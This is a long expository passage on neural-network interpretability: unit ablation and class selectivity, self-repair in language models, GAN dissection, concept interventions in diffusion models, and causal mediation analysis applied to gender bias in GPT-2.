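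Zhou and colleagues also removed units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most lowered accuracy on a chosen class. Removing five units lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, whereas removing random units made almost no difference. Removing a unit slightly raised accuracy on some classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found the same in another classifier, VGG-19, where removing 10% or 25% of a layer's filters lowered accuracy far more on some classes than on others and raised it on a few.

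### Training networks to be less selective

All these experiments remove a unit from a network that was trained with it. They cannot tell whether the network could have done as well without learning selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested that by changing the training. They added a term to the loss,

loss = classification error − α · (mean selectivity),

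so that a negative α pushes units towards responding to all classes equally and a positive α makes them more selective. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

A ResNet18 trained normally on Tiny ImageNet had a mean selectivity of 0.35 and a test accuracy of 51.57%. At α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. Accuracy returned to its original level when selectivity fell to 0.12, and declined steadily as selectivity dropped below 0.10. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest positive α tried, and at α = 5 accuracy was about 25%. Lowering selectivity did not improve accuracy in a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, but selectivity could be reduced by a factor of about 20 with only about a 2% loss in accuracy.

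A network could satisfy the extra term by spreading the same selectivity across combinations of units, which the score doesn't measure. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combination in each layer and found that its selectivity also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. So the penalty reduced selectivity in most of the network, but those two layers may have kept it, spread across units.

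High selectivity is therefore unnecessary for good accuracy, at least in image classifiers of this kind. This does not contradict Zhou and colleagues, because a network trained to avoid selective units has learned a different solution, and its accuracy doesn't show which units an ordinary network relies on. Selectivity may also matter more at some stages of training than others. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that it is important for learning in the first few passes through the training data.

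### Twenty units for one class

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) extended the class-by-class approach in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They studied a VGG-16 classifier trained on Places and set units to zero in its last convolutional layer, which has 512 units. For each class, they measured how accurately the network could tell that class from all the others, on a balanced test where random guessing would be 50% accurate. They ranked the units by how much removing each one alone reduced this accuracy on training images, then measured the effect of removing groups of units on held-out images.

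The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The two accuracy columns use different tests, and guessing among all 365 classes would score only 0.27%. Results for the other classes were similar. Removing a class's 20 most important units lowered accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0%, close to guessing, while removing the other 492 units instead lowered it by only 3.6 points on average.

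Removing the 20 units shows that the network needs them for the class, and keeping only those 20 shows that they are nearly enough, given the rest of the network. The second test also checks for a weakness in the ranking. Removing only one of two duplicate units does little damage, so both would rank low. If many such units had been essential, removing all 492 should have lowered accuracy by far more than 3.6 points.

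Bau and colleagues then compared the units' importance with their labels from Network Dissection. Units that were among the four most important for many classes matched visual concepts best, and units that were important for one class or none matched worst. This helps to explain the earlier disagreement, because class selectivity can give low scores to the kind of unit that is easiest to interpret visually. A bed detector, for example, is useful for bedrooms, youth hostels and hotel rooms, so it scores lower on selectivity than a unit that responds only to bedrooms.

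Bau and colleagues also found evidence without switching units off. They made tiny changes to over 1,000 images that caused the network to misclassify them. The units whose peak activations changed most were those that ablation had identified as important for the original class and for the class the network wrongly predicted.

Removing a selective unit seldom affects overall accuracy, and networks can learn to classify well with much less selectivity than they normally develop. But an ordinary classifier does use its selective units, and removing one mainly reduces accuracy on a few classes, which are often related to what the unit responds to. Morcos and colleagues were right to warn against taking a clear picture of a unit as a sign of its general importance, but this does not show that the pictures are wrong about what the units do.

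### Why a null result is weak evidence

An ablation can change nothing even when the network uses the component. The example network does not use C, but suppose that its output were y = max(A, B) instead. At x = 1, setting A to zero leaves y at 1 because B is still on, and setting B to zero leaves y at 1 because A is still on. Setting both to zero brings y down to 0.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a real case of this kind. Amjad and colleagues got the same result as Morcos and colleagues when they removed single units, but when they removed several together, selectivity appeared mildly beneficial. Leavitt and Morcos accept that redundancy can make single-unit ablation misleading, and cite this as one of their reasons for changing the training instead.

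Some training methods encourage redundancy. Dropout switches off random units at each training step, and a network is more robust to this if several units carry the same information. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing any single unit did much less damage to the class it affected most. Ablating that layer's units one at a time would identify few as important, even though the layer as a whole still worked.

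A duplicate is already active in the normal run. Later layers can also compensate by changing what they do once something is missing. Take a network with

A = x, D = max(0, x − A), y = A + D.

In a normal run D is always 0, so a researcher who only watched the network would think D was dead. Setting A to zero while x = 1 switches D on, and y stays 1. Removing D alone also has no effect on y, since D was already 0. Only removing both changes y, which shows that D is a backup for A.

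McGrath and colleagues found this kind of compensation in a language model and named it the Hydra effect. When they ablated one attention layer, a later layer changed its output and partly made up for the ablation. The model had been trained without dropout, so the compensation cannot have come from training with units switched off.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation on ordinary text after removing individual attention heads from models of several families and sizes. To see how researchers detect it, suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of the correct token. If everything after the head stayed the same, removing it would lower that logit by 2. If the logit falls by only 0.6, later parts of the model have restored 1.4. Rushing and Nanda found that the repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between texts. On some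 texts it overshot, leaving the logit higher than before the head was removed.

Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before the model computes the logits. If removing a head shrinks that size by 5%, the division makes every remaining contribution about 5% larger, including those that favour the correct token. This can happen even if no component has learned a backup role. Rushing and Nanda also found small sets of neurons that contributed to the repair.

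The natural response is to remove components in groups, but the number of groups grows quickly. A layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs and over 22 million triples. The effect of removing a group also need not equal the sum of the effects of removing its members one at a time. In the original example network at x = 1, zeroing A lowers the output by 4 and zeroing B lowers it by 5, but zeroing both lowers it by only 6, because either removal alone eliminates the shared term 3AB. When components are redundant, removing the whole group has a larger effect than the individual removals combined.

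*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) reports both levels of redundancy in a language model with 125 million parameters. A quarter of each MLP layer's budget went to units that compute explicit logical combinations, such as "this feature and not that one". Removing these logical units from one layer at a time raised the loss by about 3.5 nats, summed over all layers, but removing them from every layer at once raised it by 5.16. (A nat is the unit of loss when it is computed with natural logarithms, and a rise of 0.001 nats makes the correct token about 0.1% less likely.) Removing the same number of randomly chosen ordinary units from every layer raised the loss by 4.63 nats, so most of the damage was not specific to the logical units.

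One logical unit in the first layer distinguished common function words, such as "the", from content words, such as names. Ablating it changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, which would normally count as no effect. Oskin then removed the same distinction from the layer's combined output, where all the units that carry it add their contributions. This increased the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same size, and the increase was larger at function words. The model was using the distinction, but the unit a researcher would have picked to test it was only one of many that carried it.

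That result comes from a single preprint on a small model with an unusual MLP layer, and a ratio to a random direction does not measure the absolute size of the loss. The unit's label was accurate, since the unit was active when the feature was present, and the feature mattered. The ablation failed only as a test of whether the model used the feature, because it removed one carrier of the feature and left the others in place.

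## GAN dissection

Ablating one unit can miss a feature that many units carry, and ablation alone does not show whether a set of units is enough to produce a feature. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) addressed both problems in image generators. They looked for sets of units, then forced each set off to see whether an object disappeared from the picture, and on to see whether it appeared.

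They worked with Progressive GANs, whose generators turn a random vector z into a 256 by 256 image through a stack of convolutional layers. Each generator had learned from photographs of one kind of scene, such as churches, kitchens or bedrooms. Write r for the activations of one layer, h for the layers up to that point and f for the layers after it. Then

r = h(z), image = f(r).

Since f computes the whole image from r, r must contain information about every object in the image. Probing r for trees would therefore reveal nothing new. Bau and colleagues instead asked whether the trees at a given location depend almost entirely on a small set of units.

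A generator computes a unit's value before there is any picture, whereas a classifier's unit responds to a tree that is already in the photograph. A generator's unit can still track trees without contributing to them, because the earlier layers determine all of r. In the example network, C tracks y without contributing to it in the same way.

### Labelling the generator's units

Dissection, the first half of the method, scores units by intersection over union (IoU), as Network Dissection does for classifiers. The generated images have no human labels, so a segmentation network trained on labelled photographs marks which pixels show each of 336 object classes, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. Bau and colleagues also treated the top, bottom, left and right halves of each object as separate classes.

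Network Dissection gave each unit one fixed threshold. GAN dissection chooses a threshold t for every pair of unit and class. If M records whether a pixel is in the unit's mask and L whether it has the class label, then

t = argmax I(M; L) / H(M, L).

The joint entropy H(M, L) measures the total uncertainty about the mask M and label L at a random pixel. The mutual information I(M; L) measures how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. The information quality ratio, I(M; L)/H(M, L), is 0 if mask and label are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. In an invented example with eight pixels, a unit's activations are 9, 8, 7 and 2 on the four tree pixels, and 4, 3, 1 and 0 on the other four.

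| Threshold | Tree pixels in mask | Other pixels in mask | I/H | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| 3.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.67 |

The method would choose 5. The mask can now be as large as the object, so units for large objects no longer get a low IoU merely because their masks are small. Bau and colleagues chose the thresholds on a separate set of images to avoid inflating the score.

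One unit in the dining room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material, viewpoint and clutter. Its layer had 512 units, 31 of which matched tables or parts of tables. In a layer of the living room generator, 65 units matched sofas.

Units that match objects are concentrated in layers 4 to 7. In the first convolutional layer of the living room generator, no units matched objects well except two that tended to match the ceiling. From layer 10 onwards, units mostly matched materials, edges and colours. In their 2020 study of a scene classifier, Bau and colleagues found the most object detectors in the last convolutional layer. The difference makes sense because pixels are a classifier's input but a generator's output.

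The units in layer 4 also vary with what each generator learned to draw. In *Visualizing and Understanding Generative Adversarial Networks*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues list matching units for 12 object classes, 27 object parts and 4 materials in the conference room generator, and for 7 classes, 13 parts and 2 materials in the church generator. More classes had matching units when the discriminator could compare images within a batch during training. This change also made the images more realistic, but that does not show that the additional units caused the improvement.

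### Where people and the segmentation network disagree

Bau and colleagues checked the automatic labels for the 512 units in layer 4 of a living room generator. Between five and nine people looked at the images that activated each unit most and described the highlighted patches in one or two words. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The automatic method gave 154 of these units a confident label, and 104 of those labels matched the word people had used. Most of the others were close, such as "ottoman" where people had written "sofa". A second group then judged the 154 automatic labels, and for 149 of them, most raters accepted the label.

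People rejected the five labels because they judged the units from a different set of images than the method used. They called one unit a sofa unit after viewing its top 20 images, but across the 1,000 images the method used, the unit mostly marked ceilings. Top-activating examples often misrepresent a unit's overall behaviour, and here the rejected label, "ceiling", probably described it better than "sofa" did.

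For the other 47 units, people agreed on a word but the method had no confident label. One of these units consistently marked the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures, and the segmentation network has no class for such bars. A missing label can therefore mean that the list of concepts is too short.

### Forcing units on and off

Intervention, the second half of the method, changes the activations of a set of units U at a set of positions P in their feature maps. Ablation sets these activations to 0, and insertion sets them to a constant k. All other activations stay the same, and f computes the image from the modified activations.

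The constant k has one value for each unit and depends on the class. For doors, each value is the unit's average activation at positions where the generated image contains a door, with more weight on positions that the door covers more fully. Setting every unit at a position to its value in k therefore tends to produce a door there, and the remaining task is to find the few units responsible.

Write s(image) for the amount of the class that the segmentation network finds at P. The average causal effect is

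ACE = E[s(image with U at k)] − E[s(image with U at 0)],

averaged over random vectors and positions. To compare rare classes with common ones, Bau and colleagues divide s by its average in unmodified images.

In the example network, let y be the amount of the object and let x be 0 or 1 equally often. All three units are at 1 when the object is present, so k is 1 for each of them. Leaving out the final division gives these values:

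| Units forced | Average y, forced on | Average y, forced off | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| B | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | 6 | 0 | 6 |

C has an IoU of 1 and an ACE of 0. The average y is 3 in the undisturbed network, so ablation contributes 2 to A's ACE of 2.5 and insertion contributes 0.5. A set of units can therefore have a high ACE mainly because ablating it removes an object, even if inserting it does little to create one.

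### Searching for a set of units

There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512, so nobody can try them all. Bau and colleagues gave each unit a number α between 0 and 1 that determines how strongly to intervene on it. The partly ablated and partly inserted activations are

off: (1 − α) r
on: αk + (1 − α) r.

At α = 0 the unit keeps its own value, and at α = 1 the intervention is complete. Because α varies continuously, gradient descent can adjust all the numbers together to minimise

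−ACE(α) + λ‖α‖,

where ‖α‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared α values and λ sets how much the search penalises large interventions. After every step, the procedure resets any α outside the range to 0 or 1.

The search starts with each unit's α set to its IoU for the class divided by the highest IoU of any unit. Most of a church picture is sky, grass or trees, where no door would appear, so the training positions are limited to places that can show the object. Half already contain it, and the other half lack it but would show it if every unit were set to k.

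In the example network, the coefficients α for units A, B and C all start at 1 because their IoUs are equal. The ACE is 2.5α_A + 3.5α_B, and C has no effect on it. With λ = 4, the search ends with coefficients of 0.80 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, so it eliminates C despite its perfect label.

In a real generator, the ACE is not a simple sum, and gradient descent may miss the best set of units. The penalty also shrinks the α values as a whole but may not set most of them to 0. Bau and colleagues therefore ranked the units by α and kept the top 20, so that every class and generator got a set of the same size.

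### Removing trees, people and chairs

Ablating more tree units in the church generator removed more trees but left the buildings. Units ranked by the search had a stronger effect than units ranked by IoU. In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues chose 20 tree units by IoU alone, and ablating them still removed 53.3% of tree pixels across 10,000 images.

After the ablation, walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. The 2020 paper takes this as a strong sign that the generator computes parts of the building that are hidden in the finished picture. However, the later layers might construct a plausible wall only after the ablation, and the pictures alone don't show which explanation is correct.

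A single unit's activation is also a weak indicator of whether an object is present. The 2020 paper took the unit in the kitchen generator that best matched windows and used its highest activation to predict whether the picture would contain a large window. The prediction was right 78.2% of the time, but many pictures had large windows even though the unit was inactive, so other units must be able to produce windows without it.

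Bau and colleagues also ablated sets of 20 units in the conference room generator and counted the pixels that disappeared in 1,000 random images. Most of the people, curtains and windows disappeared. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but almost never vanished. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms, and in some scenes paintings or similar objects took their place.

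The paper suggests that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned no alternative to it. This explanation fits the examples, since conference rooms nearly always have chairs and bedrooms nearly always have windows. However, it remains a hypothesis because the experiments did not vary how often an object appeared in the training photographs.

### Units that cause artefacts

Ablation can also improve the generated images. Bau and colleagues looked at the ten images, from a sample of 1,000, that most activated each unit of layer 4, and picked out 20 units whose images had visible flaws. This took about ten minutes. They set those units to zero and measured the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when the two are more similar.

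| Version | FID | Preferred to the original images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.16 | – |
| 20 artefact units ablated | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units ablated | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The control with random units shows that removing 20 units makes no difference by itself. The gain was also not limited to one automatic score, since it appeared in 20,000 human judgements. However, the FID was computed on 10,000 generated images that strongly activated the artefact units, so it measures how well the ablation repairs bad pictures, not how much it improves an average one. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short version for a talk, reports an FID of 52.87 before ablation and 32.11 after, and a preference of 79.0%. The FID falls by 39% there and by 37% in the main paper, so the conclusion does not depend on which version is right.

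An automatic search did nearly as well at finding the units. For each unit, Bau and colleagues generated 200,000 images, kept the 10,000 that activated it most, and computed the FID of those images. People had flagged 10 of the 20 units with the worst scores.

The same score also helps remove false labels. An older GAN generated bedrooms so distorted that the segmentation network found sky, ground and buildings in them, and these labels disappeared when Bau and colleagues excluded units with a high FID. The ACE depends on the same segmentation network, so an intervention that distorts the image could also produce a false effect.

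### Inserting a door

To insert a door, Bau and colleagues set 20 door units in the church generator to their values in k at one position in layer 4. Layer 4 has an 8 by 8 grid, so one position corresponds to a patch of about 32 by 32 pixels. The intervention was identical every time, but each door's size, orientation, material and style suited the building. An existing door sometimes became larger.

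Most positions produced no door. Inserting a door worked on buildings, especially where there was a window or brickwork, and failed in the sky and on trees. The 2020 paper confirmed this by trying every position in 10,000 images.

The door units had the same values in each case, so the difference must come from the units that the intervention did not set. The effect of the door units may depend on information in those other units that there is a wall at this position, just as the effect of A in the example network depends on B.

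Bau and colleagues followed the inserted signal through the later layers to find where its effects in the sky and on the wall begin to differ. They measured how much each channel changed relative to its usual size, then averaged over channels. The small change in layer 4 grew with each layer until it peaked at layer 12. By layer 14 it was larger near buildings than near trees or sky.

This shows that later processing depends on the surroundings, but not which units are responsible. A layer could change a great deal without affecting whether the door appears, which could depend on a small change in a few channels. The paper does not explain why a door cannot be inserted in the sky or how later layers suppress the signal. Researchers could investigate by inserting the door units while holding selected later units at the values they had without the insertion, then checking whether the result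 changes.

### Pixel normalisation and the side effects of ablation

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Difference-in-Differences*, studied why ablation leaves some objects in place and makes others appear. They traced both effects to pixel normalisation, a step in each layer of a Progressive GAN that keeps activations from growing out of control. At every position, it divides the value a of each channel by the root mean square of all M channels:

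bⱼ = aⱼ / √((a₁² + … + a_M²)/M + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose four channels have the values 6, 2, 2 and 2. The divisor is √12, or about 3.46, so the three smaller values become 0.58. If a researcher sets the first channel to zero, the divisor falls to √3, or about 1.73, and the other three channels become 1.15, double their previous value, although the researcher didn't change them directly. In language models, the final normalisation partly makes up for a missing attention head in much the same way.

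Liu and colleagues separated the effect of this rescaling from that of the ablation. They recorded the divisors of layers 4 to 13 in a normal run and reused them in a run with 20 painting units ablated. The paintings in the conference room vanished along with the wall around them, leaving a yellow area. When the network computed new divisors as usual, wall replaced the paintings, and doors appeared on what had been plain wall.

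The comparison of these two ablated runs is the clearest evidence in the paper. The paper's formal measure also uses runs with all units intact, and subtracts the effect of ablation under the old divisors from its effect under the new ones. In the four-channel example, this gives 0 for the three surviving channels, because the new divisor doubles them whether or not the first channel is on. The measure can therefore miss the rescaling it is meant to isolate. Reusing the old divisors also has a drawback, because it gives later layers a weaker signal than normalisation ever allows, which might partly explain the yellow area.

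Liu and colleagues also explain more concretely why chairs persisted. When they ablated the units with the highest ACE for each class, paintings and lights disappeared within 20 units, but chairs were still there after 80. The high-ACE units accounted for no more than half of the total effect on chairs, so many weaker chair units remained, and normalisation amplified them.

When an object's units are removed, the object that replaces it seems to depend on which other units take over. Removing the painting units increased the ACE of wall, door, window and curtain units, and those objects appeared in the image. When the light units were removed, the surrounding ceiling filled the space, so the removal looked clean. Liu and colleagues studied a few object classes in a single generator and mostly judged the results by looking at images.

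This result may fit the idea that chairs are hard to remove because every conference room has them. Training on such rooms could spread chairs across so many units. The result also somewhat supports the view that later layers fill in a wall once the tree units are off, though nobody has repeated the test on the church generator's trees.

### Interventions in diffusion models

Diffusion models have since become the usual way to make pictures from text. A diffusion model starts with pure noise and removes a little of it at each step, running the same network perhaps 50 times. A researcher who intervenes on one therefore has to choose the step as well as the component, the position and the value.

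Switching off individual neurons gives mixed results, as it did in GANs. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) reports that zeroing 23 neurons in Stable Diffusion 1.5 removed the style of Van Gogh but also affected unrelated concepts. After the 14 neurons identified for "dog" were zeroed, the model could still draw dogs, much as the chairs remained in the conference room. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) compared the neurons that respond to 40 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. For some pairs of concepts from different categories, the two sets of neurons had an overlap as high as 0.71, measured in the same way as IoU. Zeroing the neurons for one such concept is therefore likely to damage the other, and both papers favor fine-tuning instead.

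Much recent work intervenes on the features of sparse autoencoders instead. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, come closest to the original GAN experiments. They split 1,280 channels of Stable Diffusion 1.4 into 5,120 features and labelled a feature with an object if the feature's IoU with the object's mask in the finished picture was above 0.5. To move an object into one quarter of the picture, they added the object's features there and subtracted them everywhere else. To change the style, they added a feature such as "cartoon" at every position.

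| Stage of generation | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edit successful | Visual change from the style edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

The placement test covered ten common objects, and chance would give 25%. A style edit counted as successful if a model that compares images with text rated the edited picture even slightly more similar to the concept, so the final stage scores 78% although the pictures hardly changed. Early style edits changed the pictures most, but rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style.

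Tinaz and colleagues could predict the rough layout from the features in the first step, when the network's output still looked like noise. Predictions were much better by the middle of the process, but by then the interventions could no longer move objects. In one case, adding the book features in a corner turned a teacup there into a book and left the original book where it was.

The intervention strength was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end, so some of the difference between stages might come from strength. That is unlikely to explain all of it, because the middle-stage interventions already distorted the pictures without moving the objects. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that early interventions need so much strength because skip connections carry part of the original signal around the modified layer.

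*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the images that activate a feature help predict what that feature can change in a picture. The test consists of 1,000 editing tasks for diffusion transformers, such as making a dress red. The method summarises each feature by the 64 image patches that activate it most. It then picks the feature whose summary best matches the text of the request and adds that feature's direction inside a mask around the object. The prompt and the starting noise stay the same, so any difference in the picture comes from the intervention.

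Matching the full phrase "red dress" can select a feature for dresses in general, so Xu and colleagues also tried subtracting the representation of "dress" from that of "red dress" before the search. This produced larger average changes towards the requested appearance, but did not consistently leave the rest of the picture unchanged. In one example, doubling the strength did not make the dress any redder but nearly doubled the change outside the mask.

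A single feature achieved up to 86% of the improvement from a comparison method that had access to the activations of a finished target image. That figure is probably optimistic, because Xu and colleagues chose the best strength separately for each task after seeing the results. They also used the same image-text model to select the features and score the pictures, so an edit could score well just by matching how that model represents a red dress. GAN dissection has a similar weakness, since it uses one segmentation network to label the units, guide the search and measure the effect.

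Two other studies use interventions mainly to check what a feature represents. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), changing one feature altered a cat's whole face, while changing another altered only the upper part. *CASL* (2026) trains features to match concepts people defined in advance, then changes those features during generation to test whether the image changes accordingly. This test is more necessary when features are trained to match labels, because the training itself partly produces the match.

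## Causal mediation analysis: direct and indirect effects

GAN dissection sets units to constants the researcher chooses. Causal mediation analysis gives a component the value it would have had on a different input, which shows how much of the input's effect on the output passes through that component. Statisticians call an intermediate step like this a *mediator*. They developed the method for fields like medicine, where a treatment can affect a disease by more than one route.

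### The drug, the headache and the aspirin

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) describes a drug that gives some patients a headache. These patients tend to take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The drug can therefore affect the disease both directly and through the aspirin.

A trial that assigns the drug at random measures its total effect through both routes. A doctor who wants to know what the drug does for patients as they now behave needs this total. But if the manufacturer finds a way to eliminate the headache, it needs to know whether the drug would still work without the aspirin patients now take for the headache.

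Pearl's controlled direct effect compares treated with untreated patients when everyone's aspirin is fixed at the same dose, perhaps zero. It doesn't answer the manufacturer's question, because some patients take aspirin for other reasons and would go on doing so. The manufacturer needs what Pearl calls the natural direct effect, which is the effect of the drug when each patient takes whatever aspirin they would have taken without the drug. *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) traces the idea to *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) and uses the older name "pure direct effect".

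An indirect effect has no controlled version. Fixing the amount of aspirin blocks the route through the aspirin, but a researcher cannot block only the direct route by fixing a variable. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken if they had received the drug. Any change in the disease must then come from the aspirin.

### The three effects in the example network

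Write x for the original input, x′ for the changed input, and M(x) for the value of the mediator on x. Y(x, M(x′)) is the output when the input is x but the mediator has its value from x′. The total effect, the natural direct effect and the natural indirect effect are then

TE = Y(x′, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))
NDE = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x))
NIE = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x)).

In the example network, unit A is the mediator and x changes from 0 to 1. The output is y = A + 2B + 3AB, and B follows the input as usual.

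| | A has its value from x = 0 | A has its value from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Input x = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Input x = 1 | 2 | 6 |

The TE is 6 − 0 = 6. For the NDE, the input changes but A stays off, so only the term 2B contributes and the effect is 2. For the NIE, only A switches on, so the effect is 1.

The direct and indirect effects add up to 3, half of the total. The other 3 comes from the interaction term 3AB, which is absent from both the NDE and the NIE because neither includes a run in which both units are on.

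Pearl proved an identity that holds with or without interactions:

TE(x → x′) = NDE(x → x′) − NIE(x′ → x).

The last term is the indirect effect of the reverse change. It keeps the input at x = 1 but sets A to its value from x = 0, which is the same as zero ablation of A and changes the output by −4. The identity then gives a total effect of 2 − (−4) = 6. The identity holds because the output with the new input and the old mediator, here 2, appears in both terms and cancels.

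In a linear model, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so the identity becomes the familiar TE = NDE + NIE. In the example network, switching A on adds 1 while B is off, but switching A off removes 4 while B is on. *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* (Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs, 2026) writes the identity as a sum of direct and indirect effects defined at opposite treatment states. The total of 6 can then be split as 2 + 4, with the interaction included in A's indirect effect, or as 5 + 1, with the interaction included in the direct effect. Both splits are correct, so A's share of the total depends on which one is used.

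The same calculation works for the other units:

| Mediator | NDE | NIE | NIE of the reverse change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | −4 |
| B | 1 | 2 | −5 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B together | 0 | 6 | −6 |

The whole effect passes through A and B, and none of it through C. The natural direct effect (NDE) for A equals the natural indirect effect (NIE) for B, because B is the only other route to the output.

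A mediator can still matter when its NIE is 0. Pearl imagines a drug that works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when given the drug. If aspirin alone does nothing, the NDE and the NIE are both zero, even though the treatment cures the patient. The aspirin's effect appears only in the reverse change, when a treated patient stops taking it and is no longer cured. The direction of the change also matters in language models, where researchers using activation patching distinguish noising from denoising.

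### Why these effects are hard to estimate in people

The NIE requires a patient who goes without the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken if treated. Because of Holland's fundamental problem, nobody can observe that amount in an untreated patient. Robins and Greenland showed that even a crossover trial, which gives each participant both conditions in turn, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions.

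*Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?* (2026) states the usual assumptions of causal mediation analysis for a study of cardiac arrest. The exposure is CPR from a bystander, and the mediator is whether the patient's circulation returns before they reach hospital. Three of the assumptions are that there are no unmeasured common causes of exposure and outcome, of exposure and mediator, or of mediator and outcome. The fourth is that the exposure does not affect anything that influences both mediator and outcome.

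The study's data may violate that last condition. A patient's first recorded heart rhythm is relevant to both recovery of circulation and survival of the brain, but ambulance crews record it after compressions have begun, and the compressions may have changed it. The study therefore presents the rhythm-adjusted results as a conservative lower bound.

Randomising treatment removes common causes of the treatment and anything that follows it, but not common causes of the mediator and the outcome. The last condition is a practical substitute for *cross-world independence*, which requires a patient's outcome under one treatment, with the mediator at a given value, to be independent of the value the mediator would have had under the other treatment. *Mediated probabilities of causation* points out that even a randomised experiment cannot enforce this independence. Robins and Richardson report that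 some statisticians consider a theory unscientific if it claims to identify quantities that no experiment can check. They show that adding variables to the causal model can sometimes make such a quantity correspond to a real experiment.

### Four runs of the same network

Holland's problem does not arise in a neural network, so four runs are enough to compute all three effects:

1. Run the original input, and record the mediator and the output.
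2. Run the changed input, and record them again.
3. Run the original input with the mediator's value from run 2. The output minus that of run 1 is the NIE.
4. Run the changed input with the mediator's value from run 1. The output minus that of run 1 is the NDE.

Run 3 computes Y(x, M(x′)) directly, and the program has no hidden common causes, so the assumptions needed in studies of patients are unnecessary here. Several explanations of what the component does may still fit the resulting effect.

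Pearl also defined effects that pass through a chosen set of paths. If x influences a component Z, which influences W, which influences y, a researcher may want only the effect along that chain. To measure it, the researcher lets each connection on the chain transmit its changed value and holds every other connection at the value it had on the original input. Estimating this effect in people requires much stronger assumptions than estimating an ordinary indirect effect, but in a network it requires only another run.

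### "The nurse said that"

Vig and colleagues introduced mediation analysis to the study of language models, with gender bias as their test case. Given the prompt "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" a probability of 22.4%. They measured bias as the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype, divided by the probability of the one that fits it:

y = p(he) / p(she) = 3.1 / 22.4 ≈ 0.14.

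They then changed "nurse" to "man". The probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio rose to about 13.1. Since the ratios vary a great deal between sentences, Vig and colleagues divided each effect by the baseline, which gives

TE = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6.

(Without rounding the two ratios first, the result is about 93.8.) The NDE and the NIE use the same scale. For a single neuron, the NIE is the proportional change in the ratio when the model reads "nurse" but that neuron is set to the value it has when the model reads "man".

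This total effect measures more than bias. A model with no preference after "nurse", and so a ratio of 1, would still have a total effect of 12.1 if its ratio after "man" were also 13.1. A neuron with a large indirect effect may therefore carry ordinary information about a word's gender, which the model needs to follow "man" with "he".

The neuron experiments combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 sentences. They replaced stereotypically male professions, such as "doctor", with "woman". A neuron here is one number in the vector at the profession's position, either in the initial word embedding or after one of the layers.

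To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences from two datasets, Winobias and Winogender. One example is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which can continue with "was caring" (the nurse) or "was screaming" (the farmer). They changed the input by replacing "she" with "he". The mediator is a head's attention weights from the pronoun to the earlier words, so the intervention changes how much the head attends to each word but not the content at those positions. This measure is closer to bias itself, because replacing the pronoun should have little effect on which continuation a model favors if the model doesn't rely on gender stereotypes.

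The main model was GPT-2 in five sizes. The table shows the average total effects, with an untrained copy for comparison.

| Model | Parameters | Winobias | Winogender | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 117 million | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 distil | 82 million | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.86 |
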